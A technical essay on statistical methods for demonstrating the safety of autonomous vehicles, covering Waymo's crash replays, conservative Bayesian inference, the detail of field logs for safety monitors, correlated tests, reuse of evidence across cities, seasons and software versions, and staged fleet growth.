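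If the original driver was speeding and the software keeps to the speed limit, the Waymo car arrives later and never meets the other vehicle, which would count as a success without testing the software. The researchers therefore shifted the start time so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted, and placed the Waymo car far enough back to drive normally before the other vehicle came into sensor range.

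| Role the software took over | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The road user whose unexpected move began the crash | 52 | 100% | None | None |
| The road user who had to respond | 39 | 82% | 10% | 8% |

In all the unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Waymo's own summary, *Replaying real life* (2021), reports that the software avoided or mitigated 100% of crashes except those in which the car was struck from behind. The figure is accurate, but it excludes the one type of crash the software could not prevent.

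The 100% in the first row is partly due to how the crashes began. Many started when somebody ran a red light, drifted out of a lane or lost control, and software that obeys traffic lights and stays in its lane does not start such crashes. Even if the 52 were a random sample, a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.6%. People caused all 52 crashes, so the sample could not include a crash that only an automated car would cause, for example by misreading a reflection. Scanlon and colleagues say that the results are not a comprehensive estimate of the effect on safety.

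In these simulations, the other road user never reacted, even if the real one had braked or swerved. Scanlon and colleagues call this generally conservative, because drivers often try to avoid an imminent collision. That is right for braking, but a road user who holds a steady course is also easier to predict than a real driver, who might swerve into the gap that the automated car had chosen as its way out.

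Drivers involved in fatal crashes are an easy benchmark to beat, so Waymo added a stricter one. *Collision avoidance effectiveness* put a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver, called NIEON, into the same Chandler crashes, leaving out those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. Before the conflict, the model behaves as the software did, for example by driving at the same speed, so any difference comes only from how the two respond to the emergency. This tests emergency responses fairly but doesn't measure the benefit of the software's earlier caution.

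Later road data are broadly consistent with the Chandler simulations. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites a 2026 analysis by Teoh and colleagues in which driverless Waymo cars were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Most of those crashes were not fatal, so the figure does not directly test the simulations.

In some later studies, such as *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), the other vehicle still follows a predetermined path whatever the automated car does. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) instead presents CrashSim, a scenario generator whose road users react, mostly by braking. Their reaction times and braking are closer to those in recorded crashes than those produced by competing methods.

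Recorded crashes are a sensible check for a tool that generates crashes. But a replay that took its reaction times from crashes alone would produce too many collisions, because crash records leave out drivers who braked early and hard enough to avoid one. Waymo calibrated its 2020 models with recordings of both collisions and near-collisions. This reduces the bias but does not remove it, because drivers who reacted early enough to avoid even a near-collision are still missing.

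## Checking whether field records are detailed enough

Replaying a takeover requires a detailed recording, and most field records are much less detailed. A log may show that a warning system made four mistakes in 50,000 decisions without showing whether it braked unnecessarily or missed a cyclist. The missing detail can make conclusions too favourable as well as vaguer, even when the developer uses a statistical method designed to be cautious.

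### Stating only the beliefs one can defend

The formula for failure-free miles uses only the test record, but a developer usually knows more before testing starts, for instance from simulations, code checks and earlier products. Bayesian inference can use this knowledge. Before testing, the assessor (the person judging the evidence) assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities are called the prior, and the test results update them.

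Nobody can justify a probability for every possible failure rate, so people tend to pick a mathematically convenient prior. If the tests produce few or no failures, the results depend heavily on the shape of that prior.

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) needs much less. The assessor states only beliefs that they can defend, such as being 80% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. CBI finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the safety claim after testing, and the assessor reports that confidence. For a system that operates without failure in one unchanging context, Zhao and colleagues derived the formula

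C = t(1 − e)^n / [t(1 − e)^n + (1 − t)(1 − p)^n]

C is the confidence, after n scenarios without a failure, that the failure rate is at most p, the rate in the claim. The developers aimed for a lower rate, e, and t is the assessor's confidence, before any testing, that they achieved it.

The worst prior has only two points. It puts probability t at e, the highest failure rate that still meets the target, and the rest just above p, where the claim is false but the record is least likely to contain a failure. The chances of a failure-free record in the two cases are (1 − e)^n and (1 − p)^n.

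Suppose the assessor is 80% sure that the invented robotaxi fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and wants to claim that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000. A robotaxi that fails in 1 in 10,000 scenarios has an 84% chance of completing 1,730 without a failure, and one that fails in just over 1 in 1,000 has an 18% chance. Weighting these chances by 80% and 20% gives 0.673 and 0.035, so after 1,730 scenarios without a failure, C is 0.673 / 0.708, or 95%. Without a prior, the usual formula requires about 3,000 failure-free scenarios to reach 95%.

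Unlike the 95% in the usual formula, the 95% from CBI is the probability that the claim is true, given the stated belief.

A weak prior makes testing longer. In this example, that happens when the assessor is less than about 56% sure of the target, and an assessor who is only 10% sure needs 5,700 scenarios. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for deaths per mile. To claim that a car is as safe as a human driver, an assessor who is 90% sure that it is 100 times safer needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. An assessor who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

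The prior confidence therefore needs good evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a backup system that can stop the car safely without machine learning, because engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods. The assessor could also consider how often similar systems that passed similar checks later turned out to have safety faults.

No amount of incident-free driving can support a claim stricter than the target. Someone who starts out believing only that the rate is probably no higher than 1 in 10,000 has not ruled out a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, so they can never claim 1 in 20,000.

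A prior is also conservative only for a particular question. Suppose that, after the 1,730 clean scenarios, the assessor wants the highest expected failure rate that the stated belief allows. The prior that produces it puts the doubtful 20% at a failure rate of about 7 in 10,000. That is below the claimed 1 in 1,000, so an assessor who reused this prior for the original claim would report 100% confidence instead of 95%. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress that the worst prior also depends on the observations and the statistical model, so it can change when a log records more detail.

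### A monitor that can fail in two ways

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026), Salako and Muhammad, the same two researchers at City St George's, University of London, work out how much the detail of field records matters. They consider a safety monitor, a program that checks each plan of the main driving software and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a danger.

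In the example, the log records every decision, along with the car's speed and its distance to the nearest relevant object. Reviewers then decide what the monitor should have done. If it allowed the plan, the rest of the recording usually shows whether that was right. If it intervened, they need a counterfactual replay like those Waymo used for takeovers. The developer keeps only the decisions from one kind of situation and one software version, such as dry daytime driving at city junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second. The result might be 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two missed dangers.

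Labelling like this takes a lot of skilled work, and developers often collected their logs for another purpose. The assessor may therefore receive only the total, four failures in 50,000 decisions.

Let P be the chance of a false alarm in any one decision and Q the chance of a missed danger. If the log separates x false alarms from y missed dangers, the chance of that record is

P^x × Q^y × (1 − P − Q)^(n − x − y)

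If it gives only the total number of failures, k, the chance is

(P + Q)^k × (1 − P − Q)^(n − k)

In both cases, the claim is about the total failure rate, P + Q, and the assessor has some confidence that the monitor meets a stricter target.

Salako and Muhammad combine the two kinds of log with two assumptions about how good a monitor can be. The weaker assumption is that the total failure rate can't be below some tiny value. The stronger one sets a separate minimum for each type of failure, so false alarms and missed dangers must both happen occasionally. Each of the four combinations gives a theorem for the lowest confidence the evidence allows.

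| What the assessor can defend | Log without failure types | Log with failure types |
|---|---|---|
| A floor under the total failure rate | Theorem 1 | Theorem 3 |
| A floor under each type of failure | Theorem 2 | Theorem 4 |

The assessor has to justify the floors. Salako and Muhammad cite, among other evidence, a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets, which found that errors persisted. Justifying a floor for each error type takes more evidence than justifying one for the total, because the assessor has to know how often comparable systems make each type of error.

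If the monitor has not failed, the four theorems give the same answer. No failure types can be missing from the record, and both expressions for its probability reduce to (1 − P − Q)^n. A coarse log is therefore as good as a detailed one for this claim.

### After the first failure

Salako and Muhammad then supposed that the monitor failed once, after a clean run long enough to support some claim with 95% confidence, and calculated how many more clean decisions would restore that confidence. Their assessor was 90% sure that the monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions, and set the floor for each type at one in a million billion.

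If the failure comes after about 900 billion clean decisions, the theorems for coarse logs require roughly 10 billion more clean decisions. Theorem 4, which uses the failure types, requires about 10 trillion, 1,000 times as many. Under Theorem 3, confidence drops to zero at the first failure, and no amount of clean operation restores it.

Salako and Muhammad point out that these rates are illustrative. At ten decisions a second, 900 billion decisions would take nearly 3,000 cars driving non-stop for a year. The following invented example applies the theorems to a more modest monitor. The assessor is 80% sure that the monitor fails at most once in 10,000 decisions, and can defend a floor of 1 in 10 million for each type.

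| Clean decisions before the failure | Claim they support at 95% | Further clean decisions, types unknown | Further clean decisions, types known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,730 | 10 in 10,000 | 8,300 | 10,200 |
| 100,000 | 1.16 in 10,000 | 9,300 | 450,000 |
| 1 million | 1.02 in 10,000 | 9,900 | 4.4 million |

The gap is small when the claim is well above the target and becomes very large as the claim approaches it. In the last row, a monitor that just meets the target fails 1 time in 10,000, and one that just breaks the claim fails 1.02 times in 10,000. A single failure of unknown type is about equally likely with either monitor, so it hardly changes the assessor's confidence.

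Suppose the log records the failure as a missed danger. The stated beliefs allow for a good monitor, whose failures are almost all false alarms and which misses a danger only once in 10 million decisions, and a bad monitor, whose failures are almost all missed dangers. The bad monitor is about 1,000 times more likely to have produced this record. Decisions without failures can offset this evidence, but only slowly, because the two monitors have almost the same total failure rate.

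Theorem 3 goes further because a lower bound on the total still allows for a good monitor that never misses a danger, whereas a missed danger in the log rules that monitor out. If the assessor's entire 80% rested on such a monitor, clean decisions then have nothing left to strengthen.

One objection is that these results come from far-fetched priors. Few engineers would believe that a monitor that sometimes brakes unnecessarily is practically incapable of missing a pedestrian. Salako and Muhammad reply that the assessor doesn't have to believe this. They argue that the belief only has to be consistent with everything the assessor could defend, and that anyone who finds it absurd should produce evidence against it.

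That is a fair reply, but only strong evidence makes much difference. If the assessor could raise each floor to 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the target, the 4.4 million decisions in the last row would fall only to 1.4 million. The infinite result of Theorem 3 is best read as a sign that the assessor has not thought about failure types, because almost any positive floor makes the requirement finite.

### Why cautious statistics can still be optimistic

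An assessor who applies Theorem 1 or 2 to a coarse log meets every requirement of CBI, but still gets a more favourable answer than one who knows the types. CBI guarantees the lowest confidence only for a given record, statistical model and set of beliefs, so a more detailed record of the same events can give lower confidence.

For a given prior, the confidence from a coarse log is a weighted average of the confidences from all the possible splits of the failures into types. For example, two failures could be two false alarms, two missed dangers or one of each. The average can't be lower than the lowest of the three confidences, but it can be well above it.

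To solve this, Salako and Muhammad calculate the worst-case confidence for every possible split and report the lowest. Suppose the modest monitor has failed twice in 20,000 decisions, and the claim is 1 failure in 1,000.

| Record | Worst-case confidence |
|---|---|
| Two failures, types unknown | 98.7% |
| One false alarm and one missed danger | 98.7% |
| Two false alarms, or two missed dangers | 73% |

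An assessor who has only the coarse log should therefore report 73%. The calculation is easy because k failures can be split between the two types in only k + 1 ways. It requires a floor for each type, because the minimum is always zero if only the total has a floor.

It is often better to find out what happened. Two failures are few enough to review if the developer kept the recordings. If one was a false alarm and the other a missed danger, the assessor can report 98.7% without further driving. Developers who can't store or label everything should at least store the failures in full.

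Logs can also omit other important details, such as driving conditions. *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) compares models that treat all miles alike with one that has a separate accident rate for each operating condition. In Popov's constructed examples, the detailed model's estimates were sometimes more pessimistic than CBI's, and could even become more pessimistic after accident-free driving.

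An example with invented figures shows how that can happen. A developer expects one accident per million miles by day and ten by night, with 10% of the driving at night, which makes 1.9 per million overall. The robotaxi then drives 100,000 miles without an accident, but 40% of those miles are at night. If the developer pools the miles, the overall estimate falls to about 1.6 (starting from simple exponential priors). If the developer separates them, the estimates fall to 0.9 by day and 7.1 by night. But if 40% is the true share of night driving, the overall estimate rises to 3.4 per million, because the extra night driving outweighs the drop in both rates.

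Popov concludes that pooled assessments, including those that use conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), are problematic. Salako and Muhammad accept the examples but argue that CBI would have been conservative if it had accounted for the operating conditions. Both positions can be right, because the problem is the choice of what to record and model, and a worst-case prior cannot correct for that choice.

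### When successive decisions are not independent

All these formulas assume that the outcomes of successive decisions are independent. Salako and Muhammad's sample log makes this doubtful. Six consecutive decisions span only about half a second, during which the distance to the object ahead shrinks from 24.6 to 20.9 metres at a closing speed of about 7.4 metres per second. At that rate, 50,000 decisions cover 83 minutes of driving. If low sun blinds the camera, dozens of failures could occur in a row, while an hour of light traffic may produce none even if the monitor is faulty.

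Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, extended CBI to account for doubt about whether tests are independent. Their model has two parameters, the failure rate and the probability that a failure follows a failure. Tests are independent if the two are equal, and failures and successes come in clusters if the second is higher. In the extreme case, a run consists entirely of failures or entirely of successes, so a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of passing every test, however many there are.

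The assessor can't rule this out completely, so they state how much they doubt independence. In the first worked example, let d be the probability that the tests are positively correlated, meaning clustered. As long as d is no larger than 1 − t, the worst case takes d out of the assessor's existing doubt about the target, and the formula becomes

C = t(1 − e)^n / [t(1 − e)^n + (1 − t − d)(1 − p)^n + d(1 − p)]

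The last term doesn't shrink as n grows. With the same 80% prior confidence, target and claim as before, the results are:

| Failure-free scenarios | No doubt | 1% doubt | 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,730 | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| 3,300 | 99% | 97% | 91% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 97% | 85% |
| 30,000 | Over 99.9% | 80% | 44% |

With 1% doubt, the assessor needs about 2,060 scenarios instead of 1,730 to reach 95% confidence, which is a modest increase. With 5% doubt, confidence never rises much above 91%. In both cases, confidence eventually falls towards zero even though the robotaxi has never failed.

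Confidence in the robotaxi's safety can fall as it drives longer without a failure, even though the extra driving does not make it more dangerous. A robotaxi that fails once in 10,000 scenarios is very unlikely to get through 30,000 without a failure. After enough scenarios without one, a problem with the tests becomes a more plausible explanation than luck. The scenarios may all have been easy, or the failure-detection software may be missing failures. Salako and Zhao regard falling confidence as a reason to investigate such possibilities.

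A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken a claim made at high confidence. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), a system passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can claim with 99% confidence that the system fails in fewer than 4.7 of 100,000 cases. With a 0.35% doubt about their independence, the limit rises to 1 in 10, because 99% confidence leaves very little room for any other explanation of the clean record.

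This decline does not occur for a system that might be free of faults, because a faultless system would have a record without failures, however long it ran. Salako and Zhao think a simple protection system in a nuclear power station could be faultless, but not driving software that relies on machine learning.

A few failures can help. One failure among thousands of successes shows that the tests aren't perfectly correlated, and confidence can then approach 100% with enough further successes. But each failure also greatly increases the testing needed. If the assessor started with at least as much belief in positive correlation as in the target, a few isolated failures leave the worst-case confidence at zero permanently.

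Salako and Muhammad found the same rise and fall for the monitor. In their model, the outcome of each decision can depend on whether the last one was correct, a false alarm or a missed danger. The more certain the assessor was about independence and the target, the longer the results agreed with the simple formula.

Perfect correlation is an extreme assumption for a car that meets new streets and new traffic every day. The developer can make that assumption harder to defend by counting one result per encounter instead of ten per second, and by sampling encounters from different days and districts. The 83 minutes of driving might then yield only a few dozen results, which is far too few to support any of the claims above, though the 50,000 decisions contained little more information.

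### Errors in the record itself

Salako and Muhammad assume whatever the log contains is correct. They do not model wrong labels or uncertain counts, and they leave out near-misses and differences in severity. In their invented log excerpt, the right decision changes three times within half a second. Reviewers of real recordings would often disagree about such borderline moments, and counterfactual replays add further uncertainty.

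Taking the minimum should also work for uncertain counts. If reviewers agree that the log contains between two and four failures, the assessor could calculate the worst case for each number and each split. That would be cautious only if the true number lies in the range, which is hard to guarantee when missed dangers leave no trace.

Records of takeovers by safety drivers, a common kind of field record, both overcount and undercount dangers. Zhao and colleagues note that a nervous driver may take over when the car would have coped, while a danger that neither the car nor the driver notices goes unrecorded if it causes no accident. As the software improves, drivers come to trust it and pay less attention, so the number of takeovers may fall partly because drivers miss more of the remaining dangers.

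The claim is also limited because it adds false alarms and missed dangers together. This treats a needless stop as equal to an undetected pedestrian, so a monitor could meet its target while missing too many dangers. Salako and Muhammad don't convert failures per decision into crashes per mile, which would require knowing how often a missed danger leads to a collision. Their results also hold only while the software and its surroundings stay much the same.

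## Carrying field data over to a new place, season or software version

Even a detailed operating record covers only one software version, in one place, over certain months. The developer usually wants to apply it to something slightly different, such as a second city, the coming summer or the next version. To do so, the developer first lists everything that has changed, compares the old and new operational profiles, and looks for conditions missing from the old record. The developer then adjusts the failure rate to the new profile, discounts the result for whatever the adjustment cannot cover, and collects new data in stages.

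The list of changes should be complete, because changes often coincide. A robotaxi company that opens in a second city may introduce new software and start running past midnight at the same time. If crashes then become more frequent, the company will not know which change to reverse, so it learns more by making one change at a time.

### Adjusting the rate to the new conditions

Suppose the invented robotaxi has had 4 crashes per million miles on wet roads and 1 on dry roads. Wet roads account for 10% of the miles in its first city and 30% in the second. Multiplying each rate by its share of a city's miles and adding the results gives the overall rate for that city.

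| | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| Wet roads | 10% × 4 = 0.4 | 30% × 4 = 1.2 |
| Dry roads | 90% × 1 = 0.9 | 70% × 1 = 0.7 |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.3 | 1.9 |

A developer who carried over the 1.3 unchanged would underestimate the second city's rate by about a third.

The adjusted figure is less certain than the original because it relies more on the wet miles, where there is less data. If the company drove 10 million miles in the first city, only 1 million of them were wet, with 4 crashes. The 95% confidence interval for the true wet rate is then 1.1 to 10.2 crashes per million miles. Even if the dry rate were known exactly, the overall rate in the second city could be anywhere from 1.0 to 3.8 crashes per million miles.

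A record without crashes needs adjusting too. Ten million crash-free miles in the first city would support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate there is below 0.3 per million. In the second city, the worst case consistent with the record is that all the risk lies on wet roads, and the claim weakens to 0.9. The general rule is

equivalent miles = miles driven / largest ratio of new share to old share

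The share of wet miles is three times as high in the second city as in the first, so the 10 million miles count as 3.3 million. If the second city has snow and the first had none, the ratio of their shares of snowy miles is infinite. The record then supports no claim about the second city as a whole, and the company has to find other evidence about snow or suspend the service when it snows.

The calculation assumes that the crash rate within each condition carries over, so that a wet mile is as dangerous in one city as in the other. That would be wrong if only the second city had tram rails, which are slippery in the rain. The company can test the assumption on the old record by using some districts to predict the crash rate in the others. If the method fails between districts, it will probably fail in another city. During supervised driving in the second city, the company can also compare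 the rates of events more frequent than crashes, such as the software recognising a pedestrian late on a wet road.

The other assumption is that the second city has no conditions missing from the old record. Weather archives, maps, traffic counts and accident databases can reveal most of the obvious missing conditions. The company should also look for missing combinations, because a record with plenty of rain and night driving may contain very little rain at night. A few weeks of driving with recording equipment would reveal conditions the archives leave out, such as horse-drawn carriages.

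### Measuring how far two profiles differ

With more than two conditions, developers need a summary measure of how much the profiles differ. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. It is 0 for identical profiles, 1 for profiles with nothing in common, and 0.2 for the two cities. The related Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each profile with the average of the two.

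These distances do not measure risk. In the invented city where drivers cut in twice as often, cut-ins rise from 0.1% to 0.2% of scenarios, so the distance is only 0.001, but the robotaxi's failure rate rises by about 40%. The two are linked by a limit:

change in failure rate ≤ distance × (highest rate − lowest rate)

In both examples the change is as large as the limit allows, so a small distance is reassuring only if no condition is far more dangerous than the rest.

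Conditions also depend on each other. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) combines weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed, each with two levels, into 32 categories. In its invented example, 40% of driving is in cities and 30% is in bad weather. Multiplying these shares gives 12% for city driving in bad weather, but the correct share is 15% because bad weather is more common in the example's cities than on its highways. Ten factors with three levels each would give 59,049 categories, most of which would have no data in any real record, so developers have to decide which dependencies matter.

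The true profile is also uncertain, because the developer has only a sample of it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore start from expected frequencies, treat these as worth between 5 and 20 observed scenarios, and add the real counts. This gives a range of distances, and a wide range suggests that the developer needs more data.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report distances of 0.0011 to 0.0045 in their example and interpret them as showing a highly representative test set, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. They had deliberately oversampled bad weather, city streets and night driving, and comparing their test set directly with the expected frequencies gives a distance of about 0.1. The reported distance shrinks almost in proportion to the weight on the expected frequencies, as it would if the counts standing in for real driving had the same proportions as the test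 set. They acknowledge that the counts and the test set often come from the same limited data, which can hide shared biases, and plan to address this. Until then, a developer should count the real conditions from a separate source.

A mismatch isn't a fault in itself. Importance weights can correct for deliberate oversampling, provided that the test set includes every condition.

### Arguing that the new setting is no worse

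Many developers have no separate crash rates for wet and dry roads, because their cars have not crashed. They may still have good reason to think the new setting is no more dangerous than the old one.

Several industries already accept informal versions of this argument. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, allows "proven in use" arguments, which rely on a system's service history. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, allows similar arguments for existing software components, as Salako and Muhammad note. French railway law requires a change to leave safety "globally at least equivalent", and American medical-device makers can get simplified approval for a device that is "substantially equivalent" to one on the market. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021)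 treats several such arguments as one family.

Service history has limits as evidence even when the setting stays the same. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its strictest safety level, but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise such arguments for leaving open how much the old record should count. In practice, they write, assessors either reuse all of it or discard it. Their alternative uses conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which reports the lowest confidence that a few stated beliefs allow. In their example, an automated car has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer, with the same software. The assessor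 holds three beliefs:

- With 80% confidence, the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios.
- With 80% confidence, it fails in at most 1 in 10,000 summer scenarios.
- With 90% confidence, its failure rate in summer is no higher than in winter.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assess the claim that a car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. They report that confidence in this claim is 0.844 after 200 summer scenarios without a failure, and rises to about 0.899 after adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

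The proof is omitted, and the confidence figures look too high for the stated beliefs. The formula from the previous section gives 0.827 for the 200 summer scenarios alone. With the winter scenarios added, the three beliefs still allow the following combination.

| Possibility | Prior probability | Chance of 1,200 clean scenarios | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 1 in 10,000 times in both seasons | 70% | 0.887 | 0.621 |
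| Fails just over 1 in 1,000 times in both | 10% | 0.301 | 0.030 |
| Almost never fails in winter, fails just over 1 in 1,000 times in summer | 10% | 0.819 | 0.082 |
| Fails constantly in winter, 1 in 10,000 times in summer | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The claim is true in the first and last rows, so confidence is 0.621 / 0.733, or 0.847. By this calculation, the winter record adds only two percentage points of confidence. The record is worth about 160 summer scenarios, so the estimate of 120 is at least the right order of magnitude.

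### Why the benefit levels off

The winter record can count against the car being bad in both seasons, but not against it being excellent in winter and bad in summer. As the winter record grows, the second row of the table shrinks towards zero, but only summer driving can reduce the third.

With the 200 summer scenarios fixed, 2,000 winter scenarios would raise confidence to 0.858, near its maximum. Confidence would then fall to 0.755 after 10,000 winter scenarios, much as it did when the assessor doubted that tests were independent. It falls because the most likely explanation of the clean record becomes a car that is exceptionally good in winter, and the assessor's beliefs allow such a car to be bad in summer. Zhao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in their 2020 model and call the later stage "too good to be true".

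Most of the result rests on the 90% belief that summer is no worse. Changing only that number gives:

| Confidence that summer is no worse | Confidence in the claim after 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.922 |
| 95% | 0.885 |
| 90% | 0.847 |
| 80% | 0.765 |

Below about 87%, the winter record leaves the assessor with less confidence than the 200 summer scenarios alone.

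Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues base their 90% on weather, light and traffic. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer, which supports the belief, but no calculation leads from those two shares to 90%. If the car fails in 5 of every 10,000 adverse scenarios and 0.2 of every 10,000 others, its overall failure rate is 0.87 per 10,000 in winter and 0.63 in summer. But if low evening sun and children playing outside raise the rate in the other summer scenarios to 0.5 per 10,000, the overall summer rate becomes 0.91, which is higher than in winter. An assessor should therefore ask which dangers increase in summer as well as which decrease.

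When the claimed failure rate is very low, even a little doubt about whether earlier evidence still applies substantially increases the driving needed to support the claim. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a strong prior belief and 69 million miles without a death were enough to claim that a car is as safe as a human driver. The distance needed to make the same claim in a second city depends on how sure the assessor is that the second city is no worse.

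| Confidence that the second city is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is more than the 69 million miles needed in the first city. Zhao and colleagues explain that the first assessment relied on a strong belief about the car itself, whereas their model for the second city has only the weaker belief that it is no worse. Although the higher figure seems to favour starting afresh, they advise against discarding knowledge and recommend comparing the results with and without it. The 2026 framework partly closes this gap by including a separate belief about the new setting.

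### When the software has changed

The same mathematics applies when a new software version replaces an old one. The 2026 framework leaves software changes to future work, but Zhao and colleagues' model covers them. The hard part is justifying the belief that the new version is no worse.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) discusses where such a belief can come from. Bug fixes succeed more often than they make things worse. Adding a safety check to an otherwise unchanged system is also likely to help. But a component can be more reliable by its own specification and still make the system worse, if the specification describes the wrong behaviour. A similar mistake can occur when the software stays the same and its surroundings change. Engineers reused the inertial platform of the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, believing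 that the new rocket would be no more demanding, and the first Ariane 5 was lost.

Littlewood and colleagues prove that starting from the old version's distribution of possible failure rates and updating it with tests of the new version can give too optimistic a result, even when the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. In an invented example, the old version is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. After 500 clean tests of the new version, this method gives an expected failure rate of 1.7 in 10,000, because a system that fails 1 in 100 times would almost certainly have failed by then. But the software change may have reduced the worse rate only to 1 in 500, which makes the remaining faults harder to find. A system with that rate passes 500 tests 37% of the time, and the expected rate is then 6.3 in 10,000, nearly four times as high.

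The case for discarding old data is strongest after a developer retrains a learned component. *Certified Control* (2021) holds that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from miles driven. Retraining can alter the software's response to every input, and engineers cannot review the changes as they can a few edited lines of code. A record of steady improvement doesn't help much. Zhao and colleagues point out that an update can make a system less reliable even when the trend is good, and that a forecast based on the trend would miss the decline until the next failure.

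Keeping the rest of the car unchanged doesn't fully solve the problem, because the main software's mistakes determine which situations a backup braking system has to handle. If retraining replaces many mistakes that are easy to recover from with a few that are difficult, the backup system's old record no longer shows how well it will perform.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), however, argue in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* that repeating substantial road testing for each version seems unaffordable. For example, the 100-car fleet with an update every two months could never provide much evidence about its death rate if it discarded all the miles driven before each update. This is a good reason to look for a valid way to reuse old miles, but it isn't evidence that they are relevant to the new version.

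Partial credit is justified if the developer has evidence about the particular change. One source is the old record itself, because the developer can run the new version on recorded scenarios. The reasoning is the same as for matched runs:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of scenarios that only the new version fails

If the new version does no worse in any of 300,000 recorded encounters, the last term is below 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. This check takes only computing time, whereas matched runs on a track would take years. If both versions give the same commands throughout an encounter, the car would have driven the same way, so open-loop replay is enough. Encounters in which the commands differ need closed-loop simulation, which brings in all its sources of error. A retrained network's commands will usually differ slightly almost everywhere, so the developer has to decide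 beforehand which differences are too small to matter. The recordings must also be a fair sample of the operational profile, and the developer must not have used them to train the new version.

A developer without this kind of evidence should discard the miles driven before retraining. In the worked examples, a belief held with 80% confidence is worth less than no belief at all, and having trained the system on more data hardly justifies even 80%.

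### Expanding in stages

Even if the old record counts as evidence, the developer still needs data from the new setting and must put vehicles there to collect it. The usual solution is to start with a small deployment. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this reasoning could apply to aircraft. Flight tests cannot justify confidence in a whole lifetime of flights, but they may justify confidence in six months of flights by a few aircraft. Experience from those six months then supports confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet.

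Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, work out how fast a fleet may grow. They estimate the probability that nothing goes wrong over a limited future period, rather than a failure rate. Their simplest model applies to machines in controlled places, such as an autonomous crane in a factory, where engineers may have good reason to think the safety system has no faults.

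Suppose an assessor is 92% sure that the machines have no fault that could cause a mishap. If the machines have run for some time without a mishap, the assessor can be 95% confident that they will run for five times as long again without one. The worst case is a fault rare enough to have caused no mishap so far but common enough to cause one soon. Such a fault has about a 69% chance of causing no mishap in the past period and an 84% chance of causing one in the next. Bishop and colleagues call the future period the confidence horizon.

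With a fleet of constant size, two months of safe operation cover the remaining ten months of a one-year pilot. A growing fleet uses up the horizon faster, because the same number of machine-months passes in fewer calendar months. If machines enter service at a steady rate, the operating time increases with the square of the calendar time, and

calendar horizon = (√(multiple + 1) − 1) × time in service

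A multiple of five shrinks to 1.45, so a year of safe operation covers roughly the next year and a half.

A warehouse robot company could use this to set its production rate. In an example from the study, 5 pilot vehicles run for two years, and then 10 more enter service every month. The pilot gives 120 vehicle-months of operation and a horizon of 600 more, which the growing fleet uses up in about 10 months. Adding only 3 vehicles a month in the first year of production, and 10 a month after that, extends the horizon to 15.4 months, which gives the company more time to notice a problem before the fleet reaches it.

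Software that drives in city traffic is very unlikely to be free of faults, so Bishop and colleagues use the model only as an approximation for the first months of driving. They assume 80% confidence that the accident rate is at most 1 in 100 million kilometres, and require 90% confidence that the next period will be free of accidents. That period can then be three times as long as past operation. For example, one car could drive for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month. Those 13 car-months would support 39 more, or about four months for nine cars. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, the approximation holds for about 100 car-months. After that, even a good car is likely enough to have an accident that the model no longer works.

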